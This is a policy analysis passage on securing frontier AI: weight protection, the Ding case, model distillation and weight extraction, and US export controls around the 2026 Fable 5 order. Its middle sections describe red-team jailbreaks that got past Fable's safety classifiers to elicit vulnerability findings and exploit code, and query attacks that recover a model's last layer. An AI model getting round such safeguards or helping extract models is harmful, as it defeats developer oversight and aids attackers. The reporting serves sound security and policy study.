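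Nobody can give a firm price for SL5 because some of the equipment it requires hasn't been developed yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public instead of the company. A company that pays for SL5 may therefore fall behind its competitors. The agenda also points out that only governments can provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence against foreign agents. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national "sprint" to reach SL5.

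RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A state willing to spend a billion dollars on stealing a model could instead train several like these, if it had enough chips and skilled engineers. Chip controls make training harder and so increase the incentive to steal weights, although the thief would still need chips to run them.

Isolation is also hard to combine with selling access, because a company that wants millions of customers has to connect its model to the internet. RAND exempted models in public use from its demand for a completely isolated network and called for more research on how to protect them. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, and so might earn more by using its best model internally than by renting it out. SL5 could suit a model used internally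 in this way.

### Technical secrets and the Ding case

A laboratory that protected its weights perfectly could still leak its training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. Weights are stored in a large file that a company can keep in one place, whereas a training method may be spread across code, documents, chat messages and many employees' memories. A spy can learn the important part from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it.

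The experts consulted worried most about people. They thought some risks, including former employees and exposed passwords, were serious even when the attackers were amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the work so that few people know the whole method. At the highest security levels, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations with outsiders. These measures would be a bigger burden than guarding weights, because researchers get many of their ideas by talking to one another.

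The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets was that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Google had designed some of this technology to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

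While Ding was still at Google, the Chinese technology company Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. He then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned, and the authorities arrested him in March 2024.

In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice called his conduct "a calculated breach of trust" in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s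 conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

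If a "feeble" theft could yield more than 2,000 pages over about a year, a well-organised one could probably yield much more. The case is less useful as evidence of what a rival gains, because Zhisuan would still have needed a factory to make chips to Google's designs, and thousands of those chips to build the supercomputer. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Google detected and reported the theft, but the material was already gone.

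Trade-secret law has one advantage over export controls, which is that it protects even a very general training method, provided that the method has commercial value and the company has kept it secret. Prosecutors don't have to show that the method is "peculiarly responsible" for some controlled product. But they can punish a thief only after the theft, and only if American authorities can catch him, as they could with Ding because he was still in the United States.

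### How distillation works

Paying customers can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, through distillation. Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train another, the student. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions that run on fewer chips.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose that a teacher has to continue the sentence "Take these tablets with ...". It gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1. The student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

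loss = −Σ *q*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

Here *q*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the token *w*, *p*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers every token. With these numbers the loss is about 1.30. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.90, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly. A single example thus teaches the student that "food" is the best answer, "water" is reasonable and "milk" is possible.

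Commercial services usually show customers only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. If the teacher writes "food", the developer sees only that word, and the loss is −log *p*(food), or about 1.61. Training on this one example makes the student more likely to write "food" and less likely to write anything else, including "water". If the developer asked the same question thousands of times, "food" would come up in about 60 per cent of the answers, and the average loss would be the same as if the probabilities were visible. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

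Text also has the advantage that the developer can use it even if the student and teacher split words into different tokens. The developer can improve on the teacher's text by discarding wrong answers, which a program can often identify in mathematics and code.

DeepSeek measured the effect in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, and the model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics test. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that R1 had helped to produce, and it scored 72.6 per cent. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model finds by itself, and a small model seldom finds the long solutions that the worked examples supplied.

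A company that distils a rival's model usually has less to work with than DeepSeek had when it distilled R1. DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed customers only a summary and the answer. A student model trained on such output learns from the answers but from fewer of the steps that led to them.

Distillation also works best on tasks like those in the training examples. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, because the models had picked up its confident, well-organised style. But the models improved little on tests of tasks that the examples didn't cover. The experiments used weaker starting models and simpler examples than companies use now, so they probably understate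 what distillation can do. Even so, a student doesn't get the teacher's weights or architecture, and it has limited capacity to store what the teacher knows.

Distillation also doesn't teach a developer how to build the next teacher model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 in 2024, warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. DeepSeek made a similar point in the R1 paper, calling distillation economical and effective but adding that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

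### Recovering part of the weights through paid access

Customers have worked out some of the weights of commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the unpublished width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

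They could do this because of how a model produces its probabilities. Just before choosing a token, the model computes a list of a few thousand numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Since all those scores come from a much shorter list, they follow a pattern, and anyone with enough sets of scores can use it to work out how long the list is and, up to a change of coordinates, what the table contains.

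The last layer is a tiny part of a large model. In DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model it holds about 0.9 billion weights, or 0.14 per cent of the total. The earlier layers do most of the computation, and the last layer converts the result into words. The same mathematics doesn't recover the earlier layers, because they include steps that are not simple multiplication and their output passes through many further layers before a customer sees anything. OpenAI and Google also changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. Such an attack would mainly help a rival learn a design detail like the model's width. A rival who wants the model's abilities would do better to collect its answers.

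### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from China. It called distillation itself widely used and legitimate when companies apply it to their own models.

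AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures as more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than one per cent of the total. MiniMax and Moonshot were mainly interested in coding and in agents that use software tools, and DeepSeek in reasoning.

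Even the smallest of these numbers could be useful for fine-tuning. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used only 10,750 examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 for its own distilled models. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. An agent can take dozens of exchanges to finish one task, and engineers at these companies may also have used Claude to write ordinary code or compared it with their own models. Anthropic's records could separate these uses, but outsiders don't have them.

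Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and loses customers to their cheaper models. Its chief executive has also cited industrial-scale distillation as an argument for tighter controls on Chinese companies. These interests don't make the accusation false, and Anthropic can see how people use its service better than anyone else can, but they are a good reason to want independent confirmation. Defending intellectual property is also awkward for Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

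The American government soon took up the complaint. It accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which Moonshot denied, and raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, the Americans warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments.

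Distillation is not illegal in itself, so "theft" may be the wrong legal word. American courts have held that copyright requires a human author, so a company would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, with some exceptions, so distillation that violates those terms is a breach of contract. Opening accounts under false identities is easier to call fraud. American companies would have trouble enforcing either claim in China.

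Reuters found firmer evidence in Chinese researchers' own publications. For its November report, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They scored and refined this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, then training a small model to do the same. Other companies have written software to automate the process and hired specialists to prepare the data.

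A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused. A team can ask an American model a hard question once and train on the answer as often as it likes. The Chinese government encourages distillation to get AI into factories cheaply, though the documents Reuters saw contained no instruction to use American models.

Military researchers do the same. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, some of which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had collected. The researchers used American models' answers to train small, specialised models that could run on their own computers. Small models suit an army because they need few chips and don't depend on a foreign company that could cut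 off access.

Together these documents show that distillation of American models is common in China. They don't confirm Anthropic's figures, and researchers who publish their methods are not the ones most likely to be using false accounts. Many of the papers also used models that were no longer the best available when the papers came out.

A developer can make distillation harder but probably can't stop it while selling access to the public. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries per account and screening for suspicious queries. But Anthropic's figures on distillation imply an average of only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A developer would therefore have to look for patterns across accounts or check customers' identities more strictly, which drives away some honest customers. According to The Next Web, the White House has promised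 to share intelligence on distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which could help them recognise a campaign that moves from one company's service to another's. These measures don't stop a rival from training on answers it has already saved.

### How much of China's progress it explains

Cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to American models would slow them a great deal if they have caught up mainly by distilling those models, but would only inconvenience them if they have relied mainly on their own engineering. An American official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

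The public evidence fits the second view better. DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI had shown anyone a reasoning model. Chinese developers have also built large base models with their own efficient designs. Building the base model takes most of the computing, and distillation contributes much less at that stage. By DeepSeek's figures, the training that turned its base model into R1 cost about a twentieth as much as the base model's final training run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also scored well above Fable 5 at following instructions, which Alibaba is unlikely to have achieved just by imitating Fable.

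But the cheap final stage of training can make a large difference to a model's abilities, as DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-weight model showed. Distillation probably explains a good part of Chinese models' rapid improvement at coding and tool use, the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax were allegedly copying. It also saves developers from finding out by trial and error what a good solution looks like, which matters most to a company short of chips.

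The best test would be to train the same base model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the real training data, and they have little reason to run the test. An independent auditor could run it without publishing the data, if Beijing and the companies agreed.

Anthropic could help by letting outside experts examine its records. If the accounts asked for large numbers of varied, carefully designed problems, and a Chinese model improved at just those problems soon afterwards, the case for distillation would be much stronger. The case would be weaker if the traffic looked like ordinary programming. A Chinese model calling itself Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a developer can collect some of it by accident.

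If American companies blocked most distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind in coding but not in other skills, that would be strong evidence that distillation had mattered. The comparison would have to account for the new limits on remote access to chips, which could slow Chinese developers at the same time.

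## American controls on unreleased weights and on access to models

A company with a closed-weight model normally decides where to send the weights and whom to sell access to. The American government has twice tried to take over part of that decision. In January 2025 it required licences to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad, but a new administration stopped enforcing the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models, and withdrew the order 18 days later.

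### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with chips but also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control was entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS had classified weights as information rather than ready-to-run software. Showing them to a foreign employee in the United States could therefore be a deemed export.

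The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ of these a second in an efficient training run, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about 290 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $140 million.

Efficient developers can build strong models with far fewer training operations than the threshold of 10²⁶. Engineers usually estimate training operations by multiplying the number of active weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The base model for DeepSeek's R1 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one thirtieth of the threshold. R1 still roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics tests. An American company that trained a secret model as efficiently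 could have sent its weights anywhere without a licence under 4E091.

The rule also left out open-weight models, in line with the general exclusion for published material. A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to a single customer in India, but not to post the same weights online for everybody. (Companies based in 18 allied countries, which did not include India, could receive them under an exception.)

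Finally, the rule exempted any closed-weight model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This makes sense, because a foreign government gains little from a secret model if it can download a better one. But it meant that the control could shrink without any decision by BIS. If *C* is the number of operations used to train a closed-weight model, *P* is its power and *Q* is the power of the best open-weight model, the entry applied only when

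*C* ≥ 10²⁶ and *P* ≥ *Q*

Suppose four closed-weight models pass the first test and score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on some agreed scale of power, while the best open-weight model scores 50. All four need licences. If a developer then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the first two closed models no longer need them. An open-weight model that scores 85 would exempt the third as well. Because nobody can recall a released model, *Q* can rise but never fall, so a closed model that becomes exempt stays exempt. The control extends to more models only when a company trains a closed model that is more powerful than any public one.

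The developer that raises *Q* does not have to be American. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one broad comparison of written answers. If BIS had measured power by that ranking, and if Anthropic had used enough computing to pass the first test, Moonshot would have removed Opus 4.8 from American export control by releasing Kimi K3.

However, no single ranking of models works well for deciding which closed models to control. A closed model could be mediocre overall but unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and a better all-round open model would exempt it from controls even though no public model had the dangerous skill. Comparing models skill by skill would avoid this, but BIS would then have to keep testing every serious open release.

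### "Rescinded" or "not enforced"

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule. A press release can't repeal a regulation, but many lawyers have since described the rule as rescinded, as does *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order to Anthropic.

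In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined whether the rule had been rescinded. The Commerce Department had written in one version of its announcement that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process, and GAO knew of no steps it had taken since. The rule therefore remained legally in effect on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement, and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations that August, although BIS did not enforce it.

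GAO also decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress so that Congress could vote on whether to cancel it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not submitted the policy and had not indicated whether it would. A later administration could start enforcing entry 4E091 again without writing a new regulation, so a company that plans to send weights abroad cannot safely ignore the entry.

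### The order to Anthropic

Entry 4E091 would have done little to restrict Fable 5 even if BIS had been enforcing the entry, because Anthropic was selling access to the model, not sending anyone its weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

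One of Fable's safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them, known as a jailbreak, and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and Anthropic received its letter on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m.

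Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down worldwide.

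On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, and whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act.

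Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion had built its product on Fable and asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

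Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Fable remained under the original restriction. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government, but he kept the right to change the list at any time.

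In a third letter, dated 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

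Legion then dropped its lawsuit. Its lawyer said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge ruled on that question, so the government could send a similar letter to another developer and face the same arguments again.

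### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Lutnick's letters contain little of the government's reasoning, but there is a serious case for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable is the same model, only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. A foreign intelligence service that got past all of them would have had expert-level hacking ability through an ordinary subscription.

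There was also evidence from outside Amazon that the safeguards might fail. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads such testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of dangerous requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him saying that the team had a technique for single questions within hours. After two more days of work, the technique sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. According to Axios, the administration also maintains that Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. If a government waits for a complete jailbreak before acting, it may first learn of one from an attack.

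Anthropic's main reply is that Amazon had found nothing dangerous. Its first statement described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later gave other models the same task, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited the one flaw. Barring foreigners from Fable does not keep this information from them if they can get it from a Chinese model.

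Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. It reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The comparisons are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless. But they don't rule out that someone would have developed the technique into something worse, as the British result suggested might happen. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable by the end of June.

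Nationality was also a poor way to decide who should lose access. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and a foreign spy could have opened an account in an American's name. The order cut these people off only because Anthropic had to shut Fable down for everybody. A general pause while Anthropic fixed its classifier would have been easier to defend, since both sides accept that a serious jailbreak would be dangerous whoever used it.

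The order also did some harm to security, because organisations in the United States and allied countries lost a tool they had been using to find weaknesses in their own systems. A smaller problem remains, because the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

Some critics suspected that the government had other motives. The law firm Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". He also called it "simply cartoonish". OpenAI's experience that month is some evidence that the government was not just targeting Anthropic. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House, and said that this process should not become the long-term default. The government was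 evidently worried about powerful models in general, though it used an export order against only one company.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An is-informed letter can require a licence only for something that is already an export. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable to find a mistake in a program, the model runs on a server and she receives a few hundred words of text and code. She never receives the weights or sees how the model works. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it used export law to restrict the mere use of a model.

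The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a model's answer does not "release" technology to a foreign national who is already in the United States. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A customer has access only to what the model writes, while an Anthropic engineer who can open the weights file has access to the technology itself.

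BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. In 2009 BIS treated renting out computing power as a service outside its rules. It issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014, the last about foreign customers who use software remotely without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on all three and that BIS still has them on its website.

The government can reply that these opinions concerned much simpler products. Fable may give a remote user expert knowledge that she did not have before, whereas an accounting program gives her back her own accounts. An agency may also change its position, but it normally has to explain why, and Lutnick's letter did not explain how using a model had become an export.

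Distillation gives the government a better argument. If a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, selling the rival access may eventually give it much of what it would have gained from the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing answers to object code. The deemed export rules exclude object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a prompt a release.

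The comparison is only partly convincing. The exemption for object code applies inside the United States, but sending object code to another country is still an export, so the exemption helps a foreign engineer in California more than one in Toronto. Distillation also happens in practice, judging by the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says Chinese companies collected from its Claude models.

Even so, distillation gives a rival some of the model's abilities but not its weights or design. Export law restricts the transfer of particular technology, and a company does not transfer its technology every time a competitor learns from its product. The risk of distillation might justify requiring a licence to sell millions of answers to a Chinese laboratory, but it hardly justifies requiring one to answer every question from a user in Toronto.

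The legal authorities that Lutnick cited also fit the order badly. One was a military intelligence regulation that applies to a list of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some basis for finding a risk that those countries' intelligence services would use the models, but it knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person. The other authority allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the public notice and consultation process that they believe the law requires for such technologies.

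The president's emergency economic powers, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, might offer an alternative, since sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law that grants those powers exempts "informational materials", and Legion had argued that Fable and its answers qualified. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### Controlling individual answers

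The answer the engineer receives crosses a border, even if the model stays where it is. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who doubts that weights are speech, has therefore raised the possibility that an individual answer is controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* develops the idea at length. Export law defines technology by what the information is for, so a working design for a missile guidance system needs a licence whether a person or a model produced it.

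The article describes tests by staff at the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on ITAR, the American arms export rules. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around any safeguards. Each model gave information, in at least one category of weapon, that the expert thought ITAR would probably control. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so it could not confirm that they were correct. The results show that the legal problem already exists, but not how much the answers would help a weapons designer.

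Training a model on public material would not necessarily protect its developer either. A model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, much as Howard Morland did when he wrote about the hydrogen bomb, and a private reply to one customer is not a publication. The article argues that the developer would be the exporter because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. In civil cases, the developer could be liable even if the customer had tricked the model.

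This theory fits the existing law better than the claim that access itself is an export, but it is very hard to put into practice. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled. A model would have to make the same decision in seconds, and the result would also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Developers could instead block every subject on the control lists, but that would make their models much less useful to engineers and scientists, who could switch to Chinese models.

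A government could reduce the problem by concentrating on a few subjects, such as missile guidance, where the information is dangerous and foreign models can't yet supply it. The article recommends something like this, and says regulators shouldn't expect developers to catch every controlled answer. For laboratory staff, it suggests the plans that universities and defence companies already use, with records of who asked what and limits on who may use which system. These could matter a good deal, because staff may work with models more capable than the public versions and without safeguards yet.

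But the theory does not justify the June order, because Lutnick restricted two whole models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The control list has entries on "intrusion software", which covers certain hacking tools, but they exempt people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. An order based on these entries would have had to separate answers that help attackers from those that help defenders, which was already the purpose of Fable's classifiers.

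### The Remote Access Security Act and other proposals

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle part of the dispute by letting BIS regulate remote access to anything under its rules. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. The firm sees the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

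The bill partly responds to a gap in the controls on chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that, once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, no American export control would stop a cloud company from renting out its chips for AI development in China. BIS closed part of this gap with its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. BIS needed no new powers over access because it attached the condition to the sale of the chips. That approach does not work for a finished model on chips that an American company already owns in the United States.

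If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt releases technology, but it would still have to decide which models to cover and whose access to restrict. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for technologies it has not yet classified. BIS would publish the technical characteristics that concerned it, so every developer could see in advance whether its model needed a licence. This would be much fairer than a private letter, though BIS would first have to find a better measure of danger than the number of training operations.

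In its statement on the order, Anthropic also supported a legal process for the government to block unsafe models, as long as the process was open and based on technical facts. The voluntary review scheme that the White House has since completed does not give the government this power.

Distillation would remain difficult to prevent even with a new law. BIS could fine developers that served Chinese laboratories, but the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's own ban. A licence requirement would stop only customers who admit who they are. To stop the others, the government would have to make developers check every customer's identity.

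## The case for controlling training data

Nobody can recall published weights, and a developer that sells access to a model often can't tell who its customers are. One response is to control the data used to train models, as Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap*. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West were at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large AI companies, and Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. The three thought the debate about dangerous AI had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and the choice of military targets.

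Their argument has five steps:

1. The methods and hardware behind AI are not special. Neural networks date from between the 1960s and the 1980s, and existing export rules already cover many of the components.
2. A military system therefore differs from a civilian one mainly in what it has learned, which depends on its training data.
3. Limits on computing power and on the release of weights don't work. Computing power is a poor guide to ability, and outsiders can extract training data and parameters from a model just by questioning it.
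4. Export law already covers some military information, so governments could extend it to the data behind military AI.
5. Personal data needs the most attention. AI companies train commercial models on it, and an enemy could use those models to watch people or pick targets.

Supporters of controlling training data cite Gospel and Lavender as a warning. These Israeli systems relied on personal data and helped choose targets in Gaza. Neither is a general-purpose model, but companies have since offered such models to the American armed forces for similar work.

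### How much depends on the data

The history in the first step is too simple, since the transformer and GRPO are much newer. But both are public, so export controls can do little to restrict them or most other methods, except those laboratories keep secret.

The second step works best for narrow systems. A network recognises tanks because it was trained on thousands of pictures of tanks, and the same algorithm trained on X-rays would find tumours instead. In 2020, Flynn similarly compared general AI software to a machine shop that produces specialised tools. He added that each tool could serve only one narrow purpose, which was a fair description of most AI at the time.

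The case for controlling training data doesn't fit a model like Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities that nobody had documented. Much of the knowledge this requires is ordinary programming knowledge, and no government could treat all the world's computer code as military data. Khlaaf and colleagues write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. If that were strictly true, controlling the right data would control the dangerous ability. But general-purpose models combine what they have learned in ways that make it hard to say which data an ability came from.

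People can also give a model personal data when they use it, whatever it learned in training. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which two students connected Meta's camera glasses to a face-search service and a language model. The service found web pages about a stranger in front of the camera, and the model used them to identify the person's name and job. Because the personal data came from the web pages, a model trained on text with every real name removed could probably have done the same, provided it could still extract information from text.

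Taking personal data out of training sets would stop a model from reciting what it had memorised about someone, but an intelligence service that already had a file on that person could still ask the model to analyse it. The example better supports restricting the sale of personal records, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose.

### Whether data is easier to guard than weights

Khlaaf and colleagues call the debate over publishing weights futile because models can be attacked through paid access. But the attack they cite for recovering parameters obtained only a model's last layer, and distillation doesn't copy the weights at all. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) concludes more cautiously that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

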